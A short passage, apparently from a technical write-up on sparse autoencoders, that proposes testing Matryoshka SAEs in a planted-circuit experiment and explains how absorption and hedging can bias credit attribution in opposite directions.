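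Adding Matryoshka SAEs to the planted-circuit experiment would directly test whether they reduce the bias. Absorption would make the measured share of the parent's credit that goes to other latents positive, while hedging could make it negative (−0.17 in the extreme case above). These values could cancel to an average near zero even if most individual credits were wrong, so the comparison should report each feature separately.
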